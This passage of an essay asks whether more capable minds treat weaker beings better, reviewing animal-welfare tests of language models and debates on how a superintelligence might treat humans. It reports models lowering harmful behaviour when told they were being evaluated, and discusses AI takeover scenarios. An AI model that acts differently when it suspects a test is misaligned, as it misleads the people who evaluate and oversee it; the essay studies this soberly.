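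Mutualists are more common in states where more people have been to university, but those states are also richer and more urban. The three go together so closely that comparing 50 states cannot cleanly separate the effect of education from the other two. Manfredo and his colleagues put more weight on the change in how people live. Someone who no longer hunts for food or loses lambs to coyotes can more easily think of wild animals as companions, and will often credit them with human feelings. *A global analysis of factors predicting conservationists values* (2022) cites their argument that such values shift as conditions change, but that campaigners cannot easily shift them. If they are right, learning more about wolves will change a rancher's values less than moving to a city would.

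In 2020, Colorado voters narrowly approved a plan to bring back the grey wolf. Support came mainly from the cities along the eastern edge of the Rockies, while most of the western counties where the wolves would live voted against it. City voters may have known more about the ecological case for wolves, but they also had no cattle to lose, so their votes, like those against whaling from countries without whalers, showed concern for animals more than restraint towards them.

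Answering a survey commits people to even less than voting does. In the 2017 poll in which most Americans believed they bought humane products, 47% said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Only a few per cent of American adults are vegetarian, so most supporters of the ban must have been eating meat from slaughterhouses. Some probably hadn't thought about what a ban would mean, while others may have wanted a rule for everyone but been unwilling to follow it alone.

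### Do countries do less harm as they grow richer?

Economists have a theory that could rescue a hopeful reading of all this. In 1955 Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. In the 1990s others applied the idea to pollution and called the result the environmental Kuznets curve. Poor countries do little damage because they produce little. As they industrialise the damage grows, and later it shrinks as people become rich enough to want a clean environment and to pay for the technology and laws that provide one. The usual test fits the equation

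**ln(damage) = a + b × ln(income) − c × (ln(income))²**

to data from many countries. If *b* and *c* are both positive, damage peaks at an income of

**e^(b / 2c)**

With *b* at 4 and *c* at 0.2, for example, the peak comes at *e*¹⁰, or about $22,000 a person.

Some kinds of pollution follow the curve, rising and then falling as countries get richer. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger (1995) found that most of the air and water pollutants they studied began to decline before a country's average income reached $8,000 in 1985 dollars. But dirty air harms voters, who can demand cleaner air, whereas most of the harm to wild and farmed animals falls on the animals themselves.

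Studies of wildlife have given weaker results. Simon Dietz and Neil Adger (2003) used forest area and the species–area formula to estimate species loss in tropical countries. They found no such curve, although governments protected more land and regulated wildlife trade better as incomes rose. Michael McPherson and Michael Nieswiadomy (2005) did find a curve in the numbers of threatened birds and mammals across 113 countries. One objection is that many rich countries have wide-ranging species that were never at much risk, or lost their vulnerable ones long before anyone kept a list. Johanna Choumert and colleagues (2013) reviewed 69 studies of deforestation and found weaker support for the curve in those published since about 2001.

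Even if the curve is real, it is less reassuring for wildlife than for air. Smog clears soon after factories install filters, but a country whose losses fall from ten species a year to one as it grows rich is still losing species. Researchers also usually infer the curve by comparing rich and poor countries at a single time, assuming that the poor ones will follow the same path. Poor countries may not be able to, because some rich countries reduced their damage at home by moving deforestation abroad.

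For farm animals, the peak, if there is one, comes at a very high income. People in rich countries eat far more meat than people in poor ones. Liesbet Vranken and colleagues (2014) found signs that consumption per person levels off and then declines, but only at incomes that few countries had reached. The number of animals killed can keep rising even as people eat less meat by weight, if they switch from beef to chicken.

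There is no clear curve for animals. A clear curve would have been consistent with the idea that informed societies become gentler, but wealth alone could also have explained it. None of this evidence isolates the effect of knowledge, because schooling, science and income grow together.

### How large is the effect?

The two Riverside studies give the best estimate of how much learning about animals changes behaviour when it works. Students cut their larger meat purchases by 12% in the first study and 18% in the second. Those are respectable results for 50 minutes of discussion, and the students were free to keep eating as before. The average effect across all trials is smaller, and some well-run trials found no lasting effect.

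Knowledge may do more for animals than individual diets show, because informed people can also vote for laws that bind everybody, such as California's limits on cages for farm animals. But diets may be a poor guide to how knowledge affects people with more to lose. A student gives up very little by skipping a chicken sandwich, while a farmer who stopped keeping chickens would lose a livelihood. No experiment has tested whether a class would persuade a farmer to stop.

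Taken at face value, restraint of 12% to 18% would offset growth in power of about 14% to 21%. To offset the elevenfold growth in chicken slaughter since 1961, people would have had to forgo about 91% of the killing.

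## Do more capable AI models show more concern for animals?

Researchers can study how concern for animals changes with intelligence by comparing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They cannot make people more intelligent to run the same test, but companies release more capable models every few months. The models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including much of the science of animal sentience, so they rarely lack the relevant knowledge. If knowledge and intelligence produced kindness, newer and larger models should treat animals better than older and smaller ones.

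Early studies mainly looked for prejudice against animals. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that language software associated farmed animals with negative words. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) reports that instructing GPT-4 to avoid speciesism only partly reduced its bias.

### What models say about animals

In 2025 Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues released AnimalHarmBench, a set of questions covering 50 species. Some questions came from Reddit and others from templates, and language models graded how much each answer raised the risk of harm to animals. Sentient Futures, the group that revised the test, wrote in *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* that the grading was flawed because it penalised answers that might help someone break the law to rescue an animal but treated legal factory farming as neutral. A model could score well by refusing to answer.

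The second version, since renamed ANIMA, has 13 criteria, such as whether an answer acknowledges evidence of pain. Another language model marks each answer as a pass or a fail on the criteria that apply. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72, Grok 4 Fast 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.65, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.56. These scores suggest that more capable models show more concern for animals, although the marking also favours long, well-argued answers. One of the developers said that models score nearly 100% when they can see the marking criteria. A model with a low score may therefore know about considerations that it leaves out of its answers.

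In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) measured separately whether AI models recognise speciesism and whether they object to it. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,003 everyday remarks, such as one praising a pigskin jacket, and people checked them. Seventeen models then labelled each remark as speciesist or not, and as morally wrong or acceptable. On average, the models called 86% of the remarks speciesist but only 34% wrong. They condemned remarks about fur most often (49%) and remarks about meat least often (28%), a pattern similar to Western public opinion.

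The same team gave seven models questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. Most of the models expressed less speciesism than the average American, yet they nearly always chose to save one human rather than 100 dogs or pigs. In another dilemma, a human and a chimpanzee needed the same dose of medicine. The models had no preference when the two had equal mental abilities, and five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee when it was the more able. People favoured the human every time. Giving priority to the cleverer being isn't speciesist, but humans would do badly if a superintelligence applied that rule to them. The models may only have been reacting to the mention of mental ability in the question, and their training data probably included these questionnaires.

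### What models do when they can act

Because a model can give advice without having to act on it, two tests from 2026 gave models tasks to carry out. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. In each of 13 scenarios, the option that best matched the request involved exploiting animals, such as a bullfight for someone who wanted an authentic spectacle in Seville. A program checked which ticket the model bought.

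Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did so much less often, down to 19% for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. Random choice is a harsh standard because a good travel agent is supposed to find the closest match to the request. Nobody has yet measured what human agents would book. The differences between scenarios are more informative. Models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They were generally more likely to avoid an activity if much of what people write about it concerns animal welfare.

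*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would give up fuel to avoid hitting animals. Models drove tractors in a simulated cornfield, and when an animal blocked the way, they could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used two units of fuel. They had more fuel than they needed. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so the models understood the controls.

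In one version of the game, the drivers were told that their score would depend on the harvest, their teamwork and their "morality", which was not defined. The other version's instructions left out morality, and neither set mentioned how to treat animals.

| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
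| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

This measures restraint almost directly. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided 99.6% of the harm it could have done when the instructions mentioned morality, and none of it when they did not. Sparing animals also required little sacrifice, since Terra harvested more corn than any other model while sparing nearly all of them. A person playing a farming game might also run over a few pigs, so the second column is weaker evidence of callousness than it looks. But the models that spared animals evidently knew that a moral agent would spare them, and they hardly ever did so without a reason to act morally.

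The effect of the moral instruction was also fragile. Brazilek and colleagues found that adding four lines on operating the tractor, with no mention of animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3% to 18%. When swerving took eight units of fuel instead of one, the rate rose from 17% to 39%.

Reasoning mattered only when the instructions mentioned morality. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran over 94% of the animals even though its instructions mentioned morality. Without that mention, it ran over nearly all of them whether it reasoned or not. Reasoning seems to have helped the model apply a principle it was given, much as it did for the people in Caviola and Capraro's experiment.

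### Do newer and larger models do better?

Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences in training. In some of these comparisons the more capable model shows more concern for animals, and in others it shows less. The travel figure for GPT-4.1 is calculated from its score under different instructions and the amount by which those instructions changed the score.

| Test | Less advanced model | More advanced model |
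|---|---|---|
| Speciesist remarks judged wrong | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 30% | Claude Sonnet 4: 21% |
| Outings without animal exploitation | GPT-4.1: about 37% | GPT-5.5: 19% |
| Outings without animal exploitation | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 23–40% | Claude Opus 4.8: 65% |
| Animals spared, morality mentioned | GPT-5 mini: 95% | GPT-5.6 Terra: 99.6% |
| Animals spared, morality mentioned | Claude Sonnet 5: 81% | Claude Opus 4.8: 99% |

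Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the tractor test, spared more animals than Sonnet 5 did. Among Google's Gemini models, the share of speciesist remarks they condemned fell by about six percentage points with each new version. Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) condemned 31% of the remarks, while a later, smaller one with 70 billion condemned 53%. Jotautaitė and colleagues found no consistent link between capability and concern.

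One conversational test seems to link greater capability with more concern for animals. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to take a position on an animal's welfare, then argued against it three times, for example by appealing to cost or tradition. Claude Opus 4.7 held to its position best, scoring 0.76 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.66 and DeepSeek V4 at 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, came last at 0.31.

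But Grok 4.3 scored lower than the much older Llama 3.3. The grading is also unreliable. One AI judge graded Claude's conversations and another graded the rest, so that Claude would not grade its own model family. When three human experts rated 40 of Claude's conversations, their scores averaged 0.27 lower than the judge's, which is more than the gap between Claude and DeepSeek. The experts also hardly agreed with one another. All seven models, even the highest-scoring ones, showed a common human bias by defending pets more firmly than farmed animals, and farmed animals more firmly than invertebrates.

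More capable models do seem to respond more to the values they are asked to follow. When the travel company's instructions said the brand favoured what was good for the "people, animals, and places" involved, GPT-5.5's score rose by at least 69 points and GPT-4.1's by only 17. In the tractor game, too, the newest GPT models changed their behaviour almost completely when the instructions mentioned morality, while GPT-4o mini didn't change at all. A capable model may therefore treat animals very gently or quite ruthlessly, depending on who writes its instructions.

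### What training changes

Companies rarely publish enough about their training to show why one model scores higher than another. Researchers can isolate the cause with small open models by training copies of the same model on different texts.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 invented reports that favoured concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The first scored 77% on ANIMA and the second 40%. The reports contained about 27 times as much relevant text, so the gap may have come mostly from the amount of text rather than its format. In a separate comparison, a model trained on such reports also showed more compassion towards humans than one trained on documents about urban density, although the reports never mentioned humans.

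Some of the reports cited fictional research showing that AI systems "naturally develop empathy for non-human entities". A model trained on these reports became more compassionate than one trained on reports that did not mention AI. Predictions that intelligent machines will be kind may therefore make models trained on them slightly kinder, and predictions that they will be unkind could presumably have the opposite effect.

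The effect did not last, however. After 5,000 samples of ordinary chatbot training, the two copies scored 52.2% and 51.7%. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the kind of later training matters. A compassion-trained model that scored 60.2% fell to 35.7% after training on general examples of helpful answers, while a copy trained on programming examples instead scored 65.2%, about the same as before. The two results differed by nearly 30 points, although neither dataset was chosen for its content about animals.

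Even the style of a text can affect a model's stance on animals. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports an experiment with a very small Llama model, using pairs of passages about animal welfare that differed in one feature of the writing. Nine of the ten features changed the model's stance. Hedged language and vivid description weakened its support for animals.

These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the effects may be weaker in a system trained on far more text. But the experiments show that concern for animals can change greatly while the model's size stays the same. This fits the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Training choices are also the most likely explanation for the differences between companies' models, though nobody outside the companies can confirm this.

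### How far to trust the tests

Jasmine Brazilek of Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI to care about animals, co-wrote five of these studies. The group's criteria for a good answer reflect that aim. Under Sentient Futures' criteria, which the group helped to develop, an answer is prejudiced if it favours saving a wild boar over a farmed pig for the sake of the ecosystem, and many conservationists would disagree. Counting dead animals or tickets leaves less room for such judgements. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* found that the revised test correctly ranked versions of one model instructed to be more or less concerned about animals, which offers some reassurance about the marking.

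A more serious problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stated values, revealed habits* argues that this problem, together with models' sensitivity to context, probably invalidates the first generation of animal-welfare tests. In the tractor game, Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 19% to 10% when the instructions called the shift an evaluation, and to below 1% when they said the treatment of animals would count. The travel team searched 3,120 transcripts and found no signs that models suspected a test, but it used only one small AI model for the search.

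The tests measured what models said, what they booked and what moves they made in a game. None gave a model power over a living animal. The models had also learned from people what people say about animals. A superintelligence might form its attitudes in some other way, and today's scores would then be a poor guide to its conduct.

### Tests for a superintelligence

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes the Shepherd Test, which would put a powerful AI among weaker agents and examine whether it cares for them, controls them, uses them for its own ends and can justify what it does. In the paper's example, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot's reward depends only on how well the household runs.

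To pass, the AI has to score highly on control, on using others and on protecting itself, while its care for the others stays between a lower and an upper limit. This is a strange standard, because the AI in effect passes by treating weaker agents as humans treat animals, and one that never exploited anyone would fail. Bouneffouf and colleagues also write that an AI that passed would avoid domesticating humans, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. They present the test as a concept and leave the simulations needed to run it to future research. HarvestBench already measures part of what they wanted to test, since its drivers have power over weaker beings and a small reason to harm them.

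In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a sentient superintelligence might judge people and lists eight possible moral principles, acknowledging that there is "no supporting empirical evidence" for them. Van Belle has high confidence in one of these, that a superintelligence might treat humans well in the hope that its own successors would treat it well. Van Belle gives a low rating to the principle that more sentient beings will be more moral, partly because power corrupts.

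## Does the human record show how a more capable AI would treat people?

No AI has ever had real power over people, so tests of today's models cannot show how a superintelligence would use it. Many writers look instead at how humans have treated other animals, the one case in which a much more capable species gained power over the others. Optimists and pessimists both use this comparison to support their views, so it evidently doesn't settle much on its own.

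### One comparison, two conclusions

The pessimists' argument goes roughly like this:

1. The fate of other species came to depend on humans because humans were more capable.
2. Humans did most of the harm without hating the animals. They wanted land, food or materials, and the animals were in the way or were themselves the material.
3. A superintelligence would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to other animals.
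4. It would therefore probably harm humans too, without any ill will.

The best-known version of this comparison comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) quotes his observation that the fate of the gorillas depends "more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. This describes only who would decide our fate, so the outcome could still be good. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, describes how the stronger party can do harm. He points out that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and that hunters wiped out the sea mink without meaning to. A superintelligence might destroy a city as readily as road builders destroy an anthill.

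The record supports the second step well, since few people who clear forests have anything against the animals living there. Eden also predicts that indifference will grow with the gap in intelligence, but the evidence for this is weaker. People feel less empathy for species more distantly related to us, but they pamper dogs and eat pigs, which are probably at least as clever. The great apes have also declined, even though they are our closest relatives.

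The hopeful argument keeps the third step and changes the others. As people learned more about animals and grew richer, they began to protect some of them, even when that meant giving something up. A superintelligence would know more and be richer still, so it would probably protect humans. Musk's version relies on the AI's curiosity. *Are We Their Chimps?*, an online essay, argues instead that an AI would identify with humans as its precursors, much as people see something of themselves in chimpanzees, and that its instinct for self-preservation would extend to humans.

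One reader replied, "You may have noticed that chimps don't have a lot of rights." The essay's author answered with the example of Jane Goodall, who spent her life working for chimpanzees. The reader doubted that Goodall's unusual intelligence explained this, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. The small link between childhood IQ and vegetarianism is consistent with that doubt.

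Both arguments start from true statements about the past, but they generalise from different animals. Whether a more capable AI treated people as humans treat mountain gorillas or as they treat meat chickens would depend on its goals.

### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that we cannot infer what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

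The reasoning is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A route planner is equally good at finding the quickest way to a hospital and to a bank robbery. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal in its memory, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. A brilliant surgeon could be a murderer, but this doesn't tell us how many surgeons are. Someone who expects 99% of superintelligences to be kind can consistently accept the thesis. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that any particular goal, including respect for humans, would be easy to build into a machine. The thesis refutes only the claim that a superintelligence would have to be kind. Refuting that claim is still useful because Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent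 Machine a Moral Machine?*, see an unspoken assumption that better performance will bring better morals.

Bostrom's argument from possible indifference to probable harm depends on an idea he calls instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will often want the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. In the human record, for example, soy farmers, cattle ranchers and gold miners have different goals, but they all need the land under the forest.

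An agent also has a reason to keep its present goals, because a future self with different goals would not pursue them. So an AI that did not care about people would normally have no reason to start. Bostrom notes that an agent might still change its goals because it wants to become more compassionate, or so that others would trust it enough to make deals with it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. The two did develop together in living things, since sight and learning evolved by helping animals survive. This is a fair point about which minds are likely to arise, but it doesn't show that other combinations of intelligence and values are impossible. A link between the two also need not make intelligent agents kind, since human values evolved alongside human intelligence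 and many people still eat pigs because they like the taste.

Skill at planning is enough to make a machine dangerous, even if it never evaluates its own goals. A chess program beats every human player without evaluating whether winning matters. This is a reply to another objection, which holds that a truly general intelligence would question its goals, as people sometimes do, so a machine that pursued paperclips without doing so would be too limited to be dangerous.

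### Could a superintelligence reason its way to kindness?

Some philosophers think that values can be more or less rational. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) contrasts David Hume's view that a perfectly rational agent could have any values with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational agent would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, then machines that design ever more intelligent machines would also produce what Chalmers calls a "morality explosion".

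Chalmers gives several ways this argument could fail. An agent might be intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, which may already include morality. Intelligence might also influence an agent's values without making them moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but is not certain. He adds that if Kant was right, people would find it harder to control the values of later systems, which might reject their predecessors' values as irrational.

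The hope in *Against Coercion* (2026) rests on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If moral truths resemble mathematical ones, humans and AIs have a decent chance of agreeing about them. The paper accepts that such an AI would follow the moral truth whether or not its designers liked it.

If Singer is right about animals' interests, an AI that understood the moral truth might treat humans very well and still close their factory farms, which people might not like.

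The usual reply to moral convergence is that an agent can know a truth without being moved to act on it. Bostrom argues that even if moral facts do motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be very good at planning yet lack the faculty needed to understand them that way. A stronger desire could also override the moral one. Something like this happened at Riverside, where students who condemned factory-farmed meat bought meat less often than other students but did not give it up.

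Some defenders of convergence rely on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that they misunderstand what internalism implies. The view ties motivation to moral judgement, but it doesn't guarantee that a machine will make moral judgements. If an AI could describe exactly what morality requires and felt no pull towards it, an internalist could conclude that the AI had not really judged anything to be wrong, but that conclusion wouldn't protect people from being harmed by it.

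According to a 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog, convergence, even if real, would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals and plans. A machine might be extremely good at achieving its objectives without being such an agent.

History offers some evidence that a more capable AI would treat people well. In a summary of his paper, Dung presents the argument that cleverer people should reason better about morality, as they do about other subjects. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Dung considers the physicist Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But many of Germany's leading scientists were Jewish and had to flee, so they hardly had a choice about whether to support the Nazis. Nearly half of German doctors also joined the Nazi party.

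A believer in convergence can answer that humans are not clever enough for moral truth to affect them much. If that is so, the human record can't support the belief.

### Would an AI be slightly kind?

People might not need a moral superintelligence if they could count on one that cared about them a little. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares debated this in online comments in 2023. Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he objected to arguments that treated everyone's death as nearly certain.

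Christiano measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weak agents get what they want. He wrote that humans do care about weaker creatures, "not much, just a little bit", and put the share at well over a millionth. Conservation spending supports his estimate. In 2019 the world spent about 0.15% of its economic output, or 1,500 millionths, on biodiversity. Much of that money protects things people need, such as clean water, but even a hundredth of it would exceed a millionth of output.

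He saw no strong reason to expect far less kindness from an AI. Human preferences are varied, and they came to include some kindness to the weak without anyone designing them that way. The more varied an AI's preferences are, the better the chance that at least a trillionth of them favour the weak. There would be little pressure in training to remove such a small preference, since satisfying it takes almost no resources. In addition, humans, the only minds of this kind that anyone has observed, have some preference for helping the weak.

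Soares agreed that a trillionth of an AI's resources could give people a good future if used in exactly the right way, but he doubted that an AI would find that way. It might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived their own requests. It might give people what they say they want, or what their behaviour suggests they want, either of which could differ greatly from what they would want after long thought. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if people met a young alien civilisation, "we'd teach them the meaning of friendship" rather than simply fulfil the aliens' own desires.

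Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes asking others what they want, and wrote that most people "would consult the beneficiaries, observe they don't want to be murdered" and act accordingly. Soares shifted his view slightly, coming to think that the argument might support at least a one in 1,000 chance that an AI would keep people alive and "warp them in some direction it prefers".

The human record partly supports both Christiano and Soares. People rescued the numbat and the *Partula* snails at some expense and for little gain, as Christiano would expect. They also routinely decide for themselves what is good for an animal, as Soares would expect. Unlike snails, humans could tell an AI what they want, but speech has not always protected weaker peoples. European colonists could ask Native Americans what they wanted and often took their land anyway.

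The two men disagreed most about how unusual human kindness is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes it to a long list of accidents, such as people's need to trade favours and their use of empathy to understand one another. He thinks an AI is very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano replied that if ten separate factors each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have some of their own.

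Christiano was impressed by one argument, that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly unintelligent, whereas companies keep training their AIs as the AIs become smarter. If kindness is a serious disadvantage in training for long enough, the training will remove it.

### What a little sunlight would cost

How expensive would it be to spare people? In an extreme case, an AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap. Earth intercepts the light that falls on a disc with Earth's radius, *R*. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, all the Sun's light passes through a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth's share is therefore

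**πR² / 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰**

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The table compares this with different levels of kindness.

| Share of the Sun's output spent on people | Compared with the sunlight Earth receives |
|---|---|
| One millionth | 2,200 times as much |
| One billionth | 2.2 times as much |
| One trillionth | 0.2% as much |

An AI kind enough to spend a billionth of the Sun's output on people could leave Earth's sunlight alone. If it spent only a trillionth, Earth would freeze, but that would still be nearly 500 times the power that eight billion human bodies run on, so the AI could keep people alive in artificial habitats.

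*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) responds to some technology enthusiasts who conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. It compares Earth's share of the sunlight to $77 of the roughly $170 billion fortune held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods businessman. Arnault will not send someone $77 unless he wants to, even though he can afford it.

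Yudkowsky later stressed that he was arguing only that a large solar system wouldn't protect people from an AI that didn't care about them. He wasn't claiming that Arnault had never done any good. The example therefore doesn't refute Christiano, who thinks an AI might care slightly about people.

People could not count on buying their sunlight either. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade saves the stronger country one hour of work in 26 and the weaker one five hours in 50. But these gains are relative to not trading. They don't show that trading is more profitable than taking the other side's land, or that the weaker side can earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

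Even an AI that cared a little might give people nothing. Suppose it divides its energy between its own projects, *x*, and people, *y*, with *x* + *y* = 1, and gives people a weight, *k*, of one millionth. If every unit of energy is as useful to its projects as the last, the AI does best by spending everything on them. If extra energy becomes less useful the more it has, the answer can change completely. An AI that maximises

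**(1 − k) ln x + k ln y**

will choose *y* = *k*. People then receive a millionth of the energy, which is far more than Earth needs. Christiano's way of measuring kindness assumes that the weak really do get a share, as they do in this second case.

Humans both protect and harm weaker species. Rich countries set land aside for wildlife once their people have plenty to eat. But people kill hundreds of millions of cattle a year despite concern for cows. "If we kill the cows, it's because killing them meaningfully helped us," Christiano wrote. People who want beef would have to give it up to spare the cows, and most care more about the beef.

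The record also suggests that the total cost matters less than who pays it. Humanity as a whole could nearly always have afforded to spare a species. Slowing ships to protect right whales would cost a tiny share of the world's income, but shipping companies would bear much of that cost, and they object. A single superintelligence that controlled all the Sun's energy would lose one part in 2.2 billion of it by sparing Earth. If a thousand AIs owned equal shares of the solar collectors, the one whose collectors blocked Earth's light would still lose less than a millionth of its energy. Sparing Earth could ruin an owner only if billions of AIs shared the collectors.

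### Kept alive, but changed

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI wanted to preserve humanity as conservationists want to preserve nature, which they think unlikely, the result could be bad for people. People protect the parts of nature that appeal to their other values, so they campaign for pandas and pay little attention to giant earwigs. They might also alter what they preserve. With better technology, many people would want to change botflies so that the larvae no longer caused agony as they fed on living animals. An AI with its own preferences might likewise produce humans who never felt lonely, or who had no music.

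Conservation funding fits the first half of this argument, since most of the money goes to vertebrates. The book's example of Australia's gastric-brooding frogs, which raised their young in their stomachs, fits less well. They died out even though biologists were eager to study them, vanishing in the 1980s before anyone had identified the fungus that probably killed them.

The second half is more speculative. Conservationists usually try to keep wild animals as they are, and many dislike the idea of editing a species even to reduce suffering. But people do reshape the animals they live with, including the ones they love. Breeders have given pugs and French bulldogs faces so flat that many of the dogs struggle to breathe, and owners choose them partly for those faces.

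Animals that people keep for a product have fared worse. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Although humans are fairly symmetrical, the AI could get more symmetry by cloning the most symmetrical person, storing large numbers of people using few resources, or replacing people with something more symmetrical. Egg producers did much the same when they bred hens to lay faster and put them in cages. Hens' lives improved where somebody with influence cared about the hens as well as the eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would live well under a superintelligence only if it cared about people directly.

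The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this worry seriously but is less pessimistic. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that developers do not have to build AIs whose long-term goals people would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. Similarly, an accountant can keep honest books without sharing a client's deepest values. Carlsmith finds this most reassuring for AIs of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make later systems safe. It is less reassuring for an AI that nobody could correct.

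### Why curiosity is weak protection

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar objection to Musk's hope that a curious AI would look after people. He pointed out that many biologists find fruit flies fascinating, but that their interest usually ends badly for the flies.

A curious AI might find misery as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It would also eventually learn what it wanted to know about people. Alexander points out that scientists have built comfortable colonies for rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI might learn faster by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest, or it might decide that some invented species was more interesting than humans. Chalmers had warned more generally in 2010 that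 people could not expect to survive in the long run under an AI that valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence.

Alexander also doubts that a company could train the right kind of curiosity. Developers can reward an AI for curious behaviour, such as exploring Mayan ruins or sending probes to the moons of Neptune. But the AI might come to want to know where every atom in the solar system is, and the easiest way to achieve that would be to empty the solar system.

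Humans have sometimes been gentle with the animals they were curious about. Jane Goodall learned about chimpanzees by watching them in their own forest. In the same decades, other scientists infected captive chimpanzees with hepatitis to study the virus. Both wanted knowledge, but only Goodall's questions required the animals to go on living as they chose. A superintelligence might likewise leave people alone for a while if it were curious about human history, but it might not if it were curious about human brains.

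### Where the comparison breaks down

A superintelligence's relationship to humans would not be quite the same as humans' relationship to other animals. Some of the differences should make people more hopeful, and others less.

The most encouraging difference is that people are making the AI. The ancestors of chimpanzees had no say in what humans would come to value, whereas companies choose the text they train their models on and the behaviour they reward. Humans wrote nearly all of that text, about things that matter to humans, and the models in one study nearly always put people before dogs and pigs. Christiano points out that AIs have strong incentives to appear kind and learn to imitate people who are known to be kind. He sees no reason why these influences would work less well than the ones that made humans kind. But an AI could learn to appear kind without being kind, and human writing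 also contains a great deal about how the strong exploit the weak.

Humans had the advantage of evolved empathy. Parents cared for helpless infants long before anyone worried about animals, and some of that tenderness seems to have spread to other species. Eden warns against expecting such traits to appear in a machine on their own. *Super Co-alignment* argues that today's training cannot produce a truly moral AI, and proposes giving machines self-awareness and empathy so that moral behaviour develops from within. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. But an AI might also lack some of the tastes behind human cruelty. It would have no appetite for meat and perhaps no interest in bullfights, furs or hunting trophies.

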